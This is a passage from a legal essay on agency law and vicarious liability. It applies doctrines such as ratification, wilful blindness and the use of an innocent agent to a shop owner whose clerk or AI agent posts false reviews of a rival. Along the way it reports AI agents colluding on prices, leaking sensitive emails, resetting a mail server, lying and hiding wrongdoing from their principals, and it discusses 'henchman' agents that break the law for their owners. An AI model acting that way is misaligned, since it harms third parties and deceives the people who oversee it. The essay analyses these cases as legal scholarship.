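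### Authority based on what the principal seems to want

Actual authority comes closest to making a principal answer for acts she evidently wanted. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, it covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and acts necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives. Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands her when he decides what to do. If a restaurant owner tells her buyer to have everything ready for a wedding on Saturday, he can order extra ice when the freezer breaks down on Friday, even though she never mentioned ice. She has to pay the supplier because her buyer correctly worked out what she would want.

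Under the same rule, a principal is liable for a tort if she leads her agent to reasonably believe that she wants him to commit it, even if he is an independent contractor. She doesn't have to ask for it explicitly. Suppose the owner of a debt collection business praises a contractor every time he threatens someone, then sends him a difficult debtor's address and asks him to handle it "the usual way". He could reasonably conclude that she wants him to threaten the debtor.

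Without a history like that, an agent usually has good reason to think that his principal does not want him to break the law. Doing so could expose her to lawsuits, and most people object to fraud. The illegality of an act is therefore strong evidence that the agent had no authority to do it. It isn't conclusive, because then a principal could escape responsibility for an agent's crime just by pointing out that it was illegal.

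Correctly guessing what a principal wants does not give an agent authority to act. Authority depends on what the principal communicates to the agent, by words or conduct, so an agent who learns her wishes only by overhearing her has little basis for claiming it.

Under section 3.09, an agent also loses authority when circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. If the wedding is called off, the buyer should stop ordering ice even if nobody tells him to. An explicit withdrawal of authority takes effect once the agent has notice of it. A clear prohibition can therefore defeat a claim based on actual authority, even though the prohibition on the bus company's card did not defeat vicarious liability.

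### Approving the act afterwards

A principal may later adopt an act that her agent had no authority to perform. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, this is ratification, and the act has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. She can ratify by saying that she accepts the act as hers, or through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that she does. A typical example is keeping the proceeds of a sale she never authorised.

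Ratification makes a principal responsible for an act because she chose to adopt it afterwards, even though her approval could not have influenced the agent. The agent must have acted, or claimed to act, on her behalf. She must also accept the whole transaction, so she can't keep the profit from a sale and reject responsibility for the lies the agent told to make it.

To ratify an act, a principal generally also has to know the material facts. An owner who congratulates her clerk on a better ranking, believing that he improved the product photographs, hasn't ratified the false reviews he used instead. But a principal who realises that she doesn't know the facts and approves anyway can be bound. An owner who says "Whatever you did, keep it to yourself, it worked" may therefore have ratified the reviews, and her words may also have consequences under the law of wilful blindness.

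An employer should not have to answer for an act merely because its result pleased her. An owner might privately enjoy her rival's fall but still report the clerk to the marketplace and have the reviews removed. Her conduct would show that she rejected the clerk's method, even though she wanted the result.

### Why someone blameless should pay

The obvious objection to vicarious liability is that it can take money from a person who did nothing wrong. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in the 1890s that common sense opposes making one man pay for another's wrong unless he actually brought it about. The employer in *Limpus* had given its drivers a card forbidding what this driver did, and it is hard to say what else it should have written there.

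Supporters of holding employers liable usually point to the employer's control, the benefits it receives, its ability to spread losses and the incentive to prevent harm. Each reason explains some cases better than others. The High Court of Australia has said that probably none is completely satisfactory for all cases.

Control explains why the law treats employees and contractors differently. An employer can change how the work is done, watch it more closely or give it to somebody else. But the right to control someone does not let an employer prevent every wrong, as the bus company found. The argument from benefit fits *Limpus* well, since the company stood to gain passengers from its driver's aggression, but it fits *Bushey* badly, because nobody gained from the sinking of the drydock.

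A business can spread the cost of an injury through insurance or slightly higher prices, whereas the same cost might ruin a victim who bore it alone. Friendly accepted that spreading losses was one function of respondeat superior, but he denied that a defendant's greater ability to pay could justify liability by itself. A shop with one owner and one clerk may also be unable to spread losses very far.

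The deterrence argument is that an employer who has to pay for its employees' wrongs will try to prevent them. Friendly was sceptical about this too. He thought making the government pay probably wouldn't lead it to screen sailors more carefully, but making the drydock's owner bear the loss might persuade it to put locks on its valves. Most modern drydocks already had automatic ones. In the review case, the shop owner can check what her clerk publishes, but the rival can do little to stop a stranger from opening twenty fake accounts. Deterrence is therefore a better reason for making her pay than it was for making the government pay.

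The best reply to Holmes is that vicarious liability is a way to decide who bears a loss that has already happened, not whether the employer is guilty. The victim is usually at least as innocent as the employer. Sir John Holt, England's chief justice around 1700, thought it fairer for the loss to fall on the person who had employed the wrongdoer and given him authority. Unlike the victim, the employer chose to have someone else do the work and expected to profit from it.

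This reply works for compensation, but not nearly as well for punishment. A blameless employer can reasonably be made to pay for the damage her clerk did, but fining her as a fraudster would be much harder to justify. The FTC's civil penalties for false reviews, for example, depend on knowledge. Limiting the rule to acts within the scope of employment also helps make it fair, because otherwise an employer would be liable for everything her staff did.

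### If a clerk had posted the reviews

Suppose the shop owner employs a clerk, has the right to direct how he works, and asks him to raise the shop's ranking. The clerk posts the twenty false reviews.

In variant A, he has only that goal and picks the rival from the ranking table. The owner is probably vicariously liable under the Restatement because he was doing the work she assigned and meant the reviews to help her shop. *Green v The London General Omnibus Company (Limited)* (1859) supports this result. A competitor alleged that the company's servants had deliberately and maliciously obstructed his business, and the court held the company responsible because their acts were connected with its trade.

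Her best defence would be that inventing customers is a different kind of work from marketing. Under the older Restatement, a court would consider how far the clerk had departed from normal methods, whether she had reason to expect such an act and whether it was seriously criminal. The defence would be stronger if he were employed only to pack parcels, since he would then resemble the footman on the coach. Actual authority is unlikely to help the rival, since giving the clerk a goal doesn't by itself authorise fraud.

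In variant B, her complaints to her sister make little difference to vicarious liability. They may help show that the clerk was trying to please her, but his wish to raise the shop's ranking was already enough. If the rival had once fired him and he posted the reviews purely for revenge, his case would be closer to Skelton's and she would probably not be liable. She probably would be liable if he wanted both revenge and a higher ranking for the shop.

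The messages could matter more to actual authority if she had asked the clerk to read all her correspondence to learn what she cared about. Even then, a reasonable clerk would not normally take her complaints as approval to tell twenty lies.

The case could be more complicated if the employer's grudge is personal. The American Law Institute's test refers to "any purpose of the employer", which could include settling a private score. The English cases refer to the employer's business, so a clerk who attacked the rival only to satisfy the employer's dislike, and not to help the shop, would be harder to fit within them. If the rival is a direct competitor, a court would rarely be able to separate the personal motive from the business one.

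In variant C, she sees the reviews and praises them. She was probably already vicariously liable, but the rival could now also argue ratification. That argument could succeed even if a court decided that the clerk had acted outside the scope of his employment, or if he were an independent contractor. The rival would need to show that she knew the reviews were false and treated them as work done for her. Telling the clerk "Great job, leave them up" would be strong evidence of this, but smiling at the new ranking would not be.

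The answer in variant D depends on who acts on her public wish. If her own clerk does, much the same analysis applies as in variant B, although the clerk has a better argument that she was communicating with him. If a stranger posts the reviews, she is not his employer because she has no right to control his work, and a public complaint does not normally give every reader authority to act for her. She could still ratify the reviews if the stranger posted them on her behalf and she knowingly adopted them. Otherwise, agency law leaves a large gap for people who announce what they want and let volunteers do it.

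In variant E, her written policy forbids false reviews, which should defeat actual authority if the clerk knew about the policy and had no reason to think it was for show. It probably won't defeat vicarious liability, because the clerk broke a rule about how to do his job while trying to do it. The card failed in *Limpus* for the same reason. She would have a better argument if she had told him to have nothing to do with reviews or other shops, since that comes closer to limiting what his job was. Even then, a court might treat him as the disobedient milkman rather than the footman and make her compensate the rival.

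## Whether vicarious liability can reach software

If the shop owner gives the work to an AI agent instead of a clerk, the rival cannot rely on vicarious liability in the usual way. The American Law Institute's rule makes an employer liable for "torts committed by employees". Committing a tort usually means breaching a legal duty, and software owes no legal duties. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, concludes that a court could apply the rule to an AI agent's principal only if it could call the agent's behaviour tortious.

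The word "employees" is also a problem, because an employee is a kind of agent and only a person can be an agent. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a child or a corporation can qualify but a ship cannot, even though maritime law sometimes makes the ship itself liable. A computer program has no rights or obligations of its own, so agency law treats it like its user's typewriter, calculator or fax machine.

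DeMott wrote around 2006 about programs that made deals within fixed limits, but the obstacle doesn't depend on how capable the program is. Even an AI agent that was better at marketing than any clerk would owe the rival nothing unless a court or legislature decided otherwise. To make the owner pay, the law would have to either give software enough legal standing to commit a wrong or find the wrong in something a human did.

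### The AI agent as a tool

If whatever a tool produces counts as its user's own act, it is easy to identify a wrong committed by a human. A person who types a libellous letter, for example, is responsible for it even though the typewriter printed the words. Contract law already works roughly like this. US statutes allow a program to make a binding contract without any human reviewing it, and *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains that the decision to use the program for transactions supplies the necessary intent. By the same reasoning, the owner would count as having written the twenty reviews herself, even if nothing the AI agent could access mentioned the rival (variant A) or she had forbidden false reviews (variant E).

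This could be harsher than the rule for clerks, because a tool can't go off on a frolic of its own. DeMott says a malfunctioning program isn't like an employee on a frolic, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. She concludes only that agency law treats the malfunction like that of any other device, not that the user always pays. If the brakes fail on a shop's delivery van, the shop generally pays only if somebody was careless. The owner could therefore argue that a court should consider only her own fault.

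Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, thinks that approach would leave many victims uncompensated. A negligence claim requires a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, but machines that learn may behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users could foresee. He also doubts that courts could apply the strict liability that covers explosives and wild animals, since some autonomous machines should be safer than the people they replace.

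The argument from unforeseeability is weaker than it was in 2021. After the vending machine experiments, a company selling profit-seeking AI agents can hardly claim that nobody expected them to cheat. The kind of harm is a harder problem, because the false reviews cost the rival sales, and US negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss by accident. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law might extend the liability of careless developers and deployers to such losses when their AI agents act unlawfully. Without such a change, the rival could lose even after proving that the owner was careless.

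### Duties without rights

Huberman proposes a new legal category for autonomous machines, "pure legal agents without legal personhood". Whoever deployed them would be vicariously liable for tortious harm they caused in the course of deployment. This rule would fit the review case, where the AI agent posted the reviews while doing its job. The owner's messages to her sister would then make little difference.

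A machine's lack of a conscience is less of an obstacle to the proposal in tort law than it would be in a criminal trial. As Huberman points out, tort law compares a person's outward conduct with an objective standard and doesn't judge character or blameworthiness. But he is mainly concerned with machines that can injure people or damage property, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Some torts involving false statements depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which is harder to establish for a machine.

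O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents. An AI agent would become a "legal actor", meaning that its actions would count as its own and it would have duties, though not necessarily rights. The law already separates the two, since it protects young children and comatose patients but expects less of them than of most adults, or nothing at all. They concede that we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but they think that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. An AI agent has a similar ability, because it can read the rule against false reviews and decline to post them.

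Enslaved people had legal duties without rights. O'Keefe and colleagues mention this ugly precedent only for completeness and reject it as a model. They also acknowledge that people may be strongly tempted to give AI agents rights once the agents become important to the economy.

If the AI agent had a duty not to post false reviews, posting them would breach it, and the owner would have a wrong to answer for. But O'Keefe and colleagues are more interested in prevention, and want the law to require that AI agents in high-stakes settings refuse to break important laws, even for their principals. The alternative is what they call AI henchmen, which are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever that serves those principals. A henchman might hide its crimes from its principal so that she could plausibly deny knowing about them.

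The idea of a henchman describes well the danger of an AI agent that acts on its owner's evident wishes. O'Keefe and colleagues expect most people to be horrified if an AI agent seriously harmed others for their benefit, but they think many ordinary people might not mind if it skipped a few legal requirements. An owner who would never order twenty lies might be happy with an AI agent that told them because it guessed she would like them. But their case for requiring AI agents to be designed to obey the law is strongest for government, and they are unsure whether the requirement should apply elsewhere, so it might not cover a small shop's marketing agent.

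### Judging conduct instead of minds

Gervais and Nay think the law can deal with AI agents without giving them a new status. They argue that legal intent has never depended simply on what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, even though corporations have no minds. Gervais and Nay would likewise let a court treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a human principal.

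Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, summarise the five factors that Gervais and Nay would have a court consider:

- how far the AI agent went beyond what a human had directed
- whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how well anyone can explain its behaviour
- where it was operating, including whether vulnerable people were using it

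None of these factors directly concerns what the principal wanted. They might help a court decide that the twenty reviews were deliberate and not a glitch, but they wouldn't help it distinguish variant A from variant B.

The argument is also partly circular. Gervais and Nay list vicarious liability among the doctrines that already attribute conduct to principals, but a court can't apply it to software until it has dealt with the missing tort and the missing employee. The corporate comparison has limits too. When a court finds that a company intended a fraud, it can usually point to people in the company who knew or intended something, but in variant A no human intended any reviews.

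In a 2024 essay, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks. They avoid the problem of machine intent by relying on objective standards, and they argue that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

Probably the best argument for making the owner pay is that, if replacing a clerk with software freed her from liability, the law would reward her for removing someone who might have refused to cheat. A court could ask whether posting the reviews would have been a tort if a human with the same information had done it. The human would serve only as a comparison, so the court wouldn't need to treat the AI agent as a person or decide what it intended.

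But the principle doesn't determine which human the AI agent replaced. The owner would usually have been liable for a clerk's wrongs, but generally not for an independent marketing firm's negligence.

### Sorting cases by who planned what

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, often prefers to compare an AI agent to a contractor. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan and act together. Yao doesn't claim that AI agents truly share plans with their users, but thinks courts can use records of an interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

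| Type of interaction | Example | Closest rule for humans or products | Who would mainly answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, with the human controlling each step | Using a calculator | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning, with the AI agent choosing the steps | An AI agent seeking a speaking slot at Davos agrees to a $31,000 sponsorship | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the steps |
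| Collaborative planning, with the human acting on AI advice | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional or the developer, depending on what the system disclosed |
| Autonomous drift, with the AI agent substituting a new goal | A companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm | An employee on a frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

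Yao applies these categories to the harmful step, not the whole incident. In the MJ Rathbun case, giving the AI agent lawful goals was collaborative planning, but writing a personal attack moved towards drift. Publishing the post without review again raised questions of collaborative planning. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

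An AI agent that serves an evident wish falls somewhere between following an order and straying from its user's aims. To classify a harmful step, Yao would first ask whether the user had set an overall goal and whether the step was an ordinary means of reaching it. A court would then check whether the step was within the agent's permissions and whether it needed confirmation, for example because it affected other people. An unauthorised step towards the user's goal still counts as collaborative planning. In variant A, false reviews are a dishonest but obvious way to climb a ranking, so the owner would not automatically be liable.

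Variant B could produce a stranger result if the AI agent stopped pursuing the ranking and attacked the rival only because the owner would enjoy it. She never set that goal, and nobody asked her to approve it, so Yao's rule seems to class the attack as drift. She would then escape vicarious liability entirely because the agent served only her grudge. A court could avoid this by counting evident wishes among the user's goals, but Yao's rule relies on goals that appear in the record of the interaction, and it is unclear how to treat a complaint to a sister under that rule.

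The comparison with a contractor is also doubtful. The owner can tell her AI agent at any time to leave other shops alone, just as she could tell a clerk, and that right of control is what makes a clerk an employee. DeMott's view that a malfunctioning program isn't like an employee on a frolic also counts against Yao's treatment of drift. A shop owner who gained from what her AI agent did has less claim to protection than the user in the Davos case, who was a victim of his own agent because he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

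Yao's most useful proposal for evident wishes is a confirmation step, in which the AI agent must describe any high-risk action and get the user's approval before taking it. An owner asked to approve twenty reviews under made-up names would have to either order or refuse them, so the agent would no longer have to infer her wish. Turning off confirmations could increase her share of the blame, but Yao would not treat permission to "send replies autonomously" as permission to invent defamatory facts. Yao also acknowledges that users may get used to confirmations, so some might approve them without reading.

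### The case against borrowing agency law

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that the comparison with human agents fails more broadly. Human agents owe their principals loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and the researchers cite evidence that AI agents fall short on all four. In one study, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner made an urgent-sounding request. Another agent in the study reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

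These are good reasons for the owner to be careful about sharing her mailbox, but weak ones to deny compensation to the rival. Agents owe these duties to their principals, so an employer still has to compensate outsiders for the wrongs of a careless or disobedient clerk.

Cheong and colleagues also point out that an AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't discipline it as it would a person. This matters less for vicarious liability, which also puts pressure on the employer. The owner can limit her AI agent's permissions or replace it, and the firm that sold it to her can change how it works.

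Cheong and colleagues' objection to the scope of employment test is less convincing. They say courts look for human failings, such as drunkenness, fatigue or personal motives, that AI agents don't have. But if an AI agent has no private life, fewer of its acts should fall outside its work. A court could also follow *Bushey*, the case of the drunken sailor, and ask whether false reviews are a characteristic risk of telling an AI agent to raise a shop's ranking. They also accept the intuition behind vicarious liability, which they describe as placing liability on whoever can best manage the risk.

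*Law-Following AI*'s lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, argued in 2022 that an AI agent that wants to protect its principal from liability can either obey the law or avoid getting caught, and that a capable agent may often find that hiding the wrong serves its principal better. The AI agent buying toner cartridges similarly weighed the odds of detection. O'Keefe added that a human agent is also personally liable, so relying on the principal's liability alone would leave an AI agent under fewer constraints than a person.

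O'Keefe mainly argued that vicarious liability requires most of the work needed for a better solution. To make a principal pay, a court needs a theory of when an AI agent's act is wrongful. For the threat of liability to influence the agent, the agent must be able to apply that theory too. O'Keefe thought it would then be simpler to require the agent to obey the law directly. Hiding a violation can reduce the principal's expected liability without making the act lawful.

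This is a good argument against relying on vicarious liability alone. But requiring AI agents to obey the law won't compensate anyone when they disobey, as some of Alice's AI agents did despite being told never to lie for her. Liability also gives companies a reason to build law-abiding AI agents when henchmen would sell better. By 2025, O'Keefe and his co-authors were calling their proposal a complement to principals' liability. They thought it would be especially useful in government, where legal immunities often prevent victims from suing.

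### When several parties shaped the wish

Cheong and colleagues' most serious objection is that an AI agent has several controllers. Agency law usually starts with one principal and one agent, but model developers, hosting companies, app makers and users all influence what an AI agent does. California prevents defendants from escaping liability just by blaming an AI system's autonomy, but that doesn't settle which defendant should pay.

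The wish may have several sources. Suppose the developer trained the model to anticipate what users want. The firm selling the AI agent then told it to raise rankings by "whatever it takes" and not to bother customers with questions. The owner gave it access to her complaints about the rival. The agent concluded that she would welcome twenty false reviews, though she had supplied little more than the target.

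Huberman would make the deployer liable, but "deployer" here could mean the firm, which put the AI agent into service, or the owner, who set it to work on her shop and gained from the result. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch separate duties that a legislature could choose from. Developers might have to take reasonable care that their AI agents follow the law, and deployers might be strictly liable if the agents don't. Users might be liable only if they knowingly used an AI agent that wasn't law-following. These duties would put most of the burden on the firm in variants A and B. In variant C, the owner would be a knowing user if she kept the AI agent running after she saw the false reviews.

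One way to divide responsibility is to ask what would have happened without each party's contribution. If the firm's AI agents also post false reviews for shopkeepers who have no grudges, the owner's messages explain only the choice of victim. If the agents do so only after reading complaints like hers, her wish explains more, although the firm still chose to let them act on private messages. Researchers can test this by rerunning an agent's decision with the messages removed, which they couldn't do with a human clerk. But contributing to the result isn't the same as being at fault, since the owner was grumbling to her sister while the firm was writing instructions for a product.

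The rival shouldn't have to work all this out before getting any money. Under joint and several liability, which Yao mentions as one of tort law's existing tools, a victim can recover the full amount from any liable party, and that party can then seek contributions from the others. But if the firm went bankrupt, the owner might have to pay for its recklessness. Cheong and colleagues also warn against holding everyone in the supply chain liable, since some of them have little practical control over the outcome. A company that only hosted the model, for example, would have had little influence on the AI agent's idea of what the owner wanted.

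An AI agent may sometimes serve a different party's wish. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Suppose the assistant firm sold advertising to a third shop, and its AI agent used the owner's account to attack the rival for that advertiser's benefit. The firm would then be the principal for the attack, and the owner would be a customer whose account it had misused, even though she had wanted the rival's rating to fall.

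## When the wrong requires knowledge or intent

A court can order the shop owner to compensate her rival without deciding that she did anything wrong, because vicarious liability only determines who bears a loss. The court couldn't convict her of fraud on that basis. Fraud generally means knowingly deceiving someone to get money or property, and most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*. Some regulatory penalties do too, including the FTC's civil penalties for false reviews.

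A clerk who posted the reviews would have known they were lies, so a prosecutor could charge him even if his employer knew nothing. But a prosecutor can't charge an AI agent, even if its logs clearly show that it planned the deception. The knowledge or intent has to belong to a human, and the most obvious candidate is the owner, who may have said only "raise my ranking".

### Expecting the wrong

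Vague wording doesn't protect a principal who wants a crime and sets up an AI agent to commit it, if the prosecutor can prove what she meant. She can also intend a result she doesn't particularly want. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a paper on tracing blame for what AI systems do, quotes a treatise under which a person intends a consequence if she knows it is "substantially certain" to follow from her acts. Suppose an owner has watched her AI agent post false reviews every time her ranking slipped, and then tells it to fix her ranking again. She probably meets that standard even if she would have preferred honest methods.

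Wanting something that can be achieved honestly, like a higher ranking, rarely proves that the owner knew of or intended the wrong. The prosecutor would need more evidence, for example that the owner had searched for ways to get fake reviews past the marketplace's filters, or had picked this AI agent for its reputation for harming competitors.

Wanting the outcome is also different from intending the crime. The owner commits no offence by hoping that her rival's rating collapses. Her messages to her sister are evidence of a motive, and they might make a jury more likely to believe that she told the AI agent to act against the rival, but they don't prove that she did.

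Recklessness is easier to prove than intent. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway, even if she thinks the harm unlikely. Many people who run AI agents with few limits fit this description, since anyone who has read about the vending machine cartels knows that an agent told to maximise profit may break the law. But recklessness is enough only for some offences, such as manslaughter, and generally not for a crime that requires intent to defraud. Someone who should have seen the risk but didn't is negligent, and criminal law seldom punishes negligence that costs other people only money.

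### Suspecting the wrong and looking away

Some principals suspect a crime but would rather not find out. The doctrine of wilful blindness treats some of them as if they knew. The US Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose opinion FindLaw reprints.

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to make a fryer for an American company. It bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He failed to find SEB's patent and cleared the product. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing American sellers to infringe the patent. Inducement requires knowledge of the infringement, and SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew about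 the patent when it started selling.

Eight of the nine justices upheld the verdict against Pentalpha. Under their test, a defendant is wilfully blind if she believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, where the traditional reasoning is that such people are as culpable as those who actually know. It rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, which required no active effort to avoid the truth.

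Giving an AI agent a vague goal doesn't meet either requirement. An owner who never opens the activity log may be careless, but she hasn't done anything to avoid learning what it contains. She would be more like Pentalpha if she suspected false reviews and asked a second AI agent to check the first one's work for legal problems, but kept it from seeing the marketplace accounts.

A company can distrust AI agents in general without believing that a particular one is probably committing fraud. Test results could help a prosecutor prove the more specific belief. If a company knew how often Claude Fable 5 had fixed prices in simulations, and let that model set its prices with a similar goal, it would find it harder to claim that it thought collusion unlikely. The prosecutor would still have to prove what people at the company actually believed, and those people might reasonably have expected the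 model to behave better outside a simulation.

A user of AI agents can also stay ignorant without trying to. Pentalpha had to withhold a fact from its lawyer, but an AI agent may hide most of its work by default. Mukherjee and Chang describe commercial tools that launch subordinate AI agents without showing the user what those agents are doing. A user who accepts the standard settings has taken no deliberate action to stay ignorant. The company that designed the tool might have, if it believed its AI agents were probably committing fraud and left out the records to avoid confirming it.

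### Acting through someone who cannot be guilty

A principal with a guilty mind isn't excused just because the AI agent lacks one. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an old English case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. She was an innocent agent, meaning someone who is used by another person to commit a crime but doesn't share the guilt, and Saunders was guilty of murder.

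Under a similar rule in the United States Code's *Principals* (2011), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as if she had done it herself, if the act would then have been a federal offence. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that Congress added this provision in 1948 to remove doubt about people who act through an innocent agent or instrumentality. Because of the word "instrumentality", a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that software can be anybody's agent.

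Aiding and abetting, the more familiar charge, is hard to apply here because it means helping someone else commit a crime, and an AI agent can't commit one. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains that wilfully causing an act requires only one guilty party, though somebody must complete the offence.

The innocent agent can even supply something the crime requires but the defendant lacks. The statute in the Second Circuit's *United States v. William Ruffin* (1979) applied only to people connected with agencies that received certain federal funds. The court held that a person without that connection could be guilty if he caused an innocent person who had the connection to do the forbidden act.

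But the defendant must personally have the guilty mind. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))* requires the jury to find that the defendant "willfully caused" the act. The shop owner's goal may have led the AI agent to lie, but that doesn't show that she meant it to. Saunders already intended to kill someone when he handed over the apple, whereas the owner in variant A intended only to sell more.

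Krook quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that the law treats an innocent agent as a "puppet". The word fits an AI agent that a user tricks into taking part in her crime, but it poorly describes one that came up with the crime on its own.

### Borrowing an employee's intent

US courts can convict a company of a crime that requires intent by treating an employee's intent as the company's. The leading decision is the US Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed to refund five cents of this so that a Detroit dealer wouldn't use the water route instead. Federal law banned such rebates. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, and the trial court fined the railroad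 $108,000 and the manager a total of $6,000.

The railroad argued that a fine would punish its shareholders, who had never authorised a crime. The Supreme Court replied that a company "profits by the transaction, and can only act through its agents". The railroad could therefore be charged with the knowledge and intent of the managers it had trusted to set rates. The Court added that the laws against rebates had been impossible to enforce effectively while only individuals faced punishment.

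A prosecutor using this rule must prove that someone acting for the company committed the offence with the required state of mind, while exercising authority the company had given them. The company's leaders need not have known. If the owner's shop were a company and its clerk posted the reviews, the clerk's intent could be attributed to the company, but if an AI agent posted them and no employee knew, there would be no guilty mind to attribute.

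The decision also provides little support for holding an owner who trades in her own name liable for her agents' crimes. The railroad objected that the statute made individual carriers liable in this way too, but the Court declined to consider the objection because no individual was challenging the law.

Some US courts combine what several employees know. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1987 case against the Bank of New England in which a federal appeals court did this. At the firm that sold the owner her AI agent, an engineer might know that the agents open accounts under invented names, while a support worker knows that clients' competitors keep complaining about fake reviews. Together they know enough to suspect fraud. It is much less clear that a court could also count a warning in the AI agent's log that no employee read. English law, according to Krook, generally considers only the senior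 people who represent the company's "controlling mind and will".

### Crimes with nobody to convict

Krook argues that these rules leave a responsibility gap, in which a crime can occur without anyone being responsible for it. In his main example, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people on the freelance site Fiverr to set up a company and organise meetings. Weeks later, the user comes back and is shocked. She didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the hired workers may each have seen only a harmless part of the plan.

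Krook considers the liability of four parties (a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired human worker) in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in only one, where a user orders a crime. Another ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the party isn't liable. Krook concludes that the law needs reform.

The count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine outcomes concern the AI agent itself, and being unable to prosecute it is no more of a gap than being unable to prosecute a getaway car. In another, the police can't identify the user who ordered the crime, so the problem is finding him. It also isn't a gap that deceived workers are innocent if the user who deceived them is guilty.

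Krook understates the problem in one respect, though. He suggests that a user who orders one crime is also responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if she foresaw it as possible. This relies on a 1985 case, *Chan Wing-siu*, whose rule the UK Supreme Court abandoned in *R v Jogee* (2016). English law now requires that an accomplice intended the crime, and treats foresight only as evidence of that intent.

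The pyramid scheme remains a real example of the gap, because none of the ways of holding the principal guilty covers a user who never considered that her AI agent might commit a crime. It is less clear that any of them should. People can suffer serious harm without anybody being guilty of a crime, as when a careful driver's brakes fail, and the scheme's victims might still have civil claims. The gap is most troubling when a principal can use it repeatedly by keeping her instructions vague and collecting the profits, though her claim to be surprised gets weaker each time the same AI agent does the same thing.

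Krook would make users strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for risks that are common knowledge. This would close much of the gap, but a court could then also convict the user who came back shocked.

### Tracing blame through a graph

Mukherjee and Chang want to find the responsible humans without treating the AI system as a person. They would look at the system's observable features, taking what it pursues as evidence of what the people behind it intended, what it can predict as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful they were.

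They then draw a graph in which people, companies and AI systems are points, and arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow is weighted by how much that influence matters for liability. The AI systems can't bear blame, so the court follows the arrows back to the people and companies.

In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends in renewable energy. CreatorBot launches other AI agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. They imagine what evidence might emerge in court and weight the arrows accordingly.

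| Arrow | Imagined evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to CreatorBot | The design put fast data collection ahead of legal compliance, internal tests had revealed the copying, and the only safeguard was a list of blocked sites | Heavy |
| User to CreatorBot, ordinary request | The user asked for a report and didn't know about the ScraperBots | Light |
| User to CreatorBot, improper request | The user told CreatorBot to bypass the access restrictions on a competitor's research portal | Heavy |
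| CreatorBot to ScraperBots | CreatorBot launched them in pursuit of its goal | None assigned, since neither end can bear blame |

After the ordinary request, most of the blame falls on the developer, so someone is at fault in a case where no one seemed to be. But Mukherjee and Chang assume very helpful evidence. They accept that under their method no one is at fault if the harm was unforeseeable and the safeguards were reasonable, so that part of the gap remains open.

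A judge or jury would also have to decide the weights, because no formula supplies them, and two experts could draw the same arrows but disagree about their weights. In variant B, an arrow could represent the owner's complaints reaching the AI agent through her mailbox. Its weight would depend largely on whether she expected the agent to act on them by posting lies, which is what the prosecutor was trying to prove in the first place.

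The problem is bigger when the wrong requires knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer as knowing about any risk identified in its system's logs, and they think this could support a claim of wilful blindness. Under *Global-Tech*, however, someone who merely should have known is only negligent. An unread warning doesn't show that anybody believed fraud was likely or took steps to avoid finding out. Engineers who saw the warnings and switched them off would be in a much worse position. The graph is therefore more useful for proving carelessness than fraud. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to five real disputes, none of which is a criminal case.

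### The reviews as fraud

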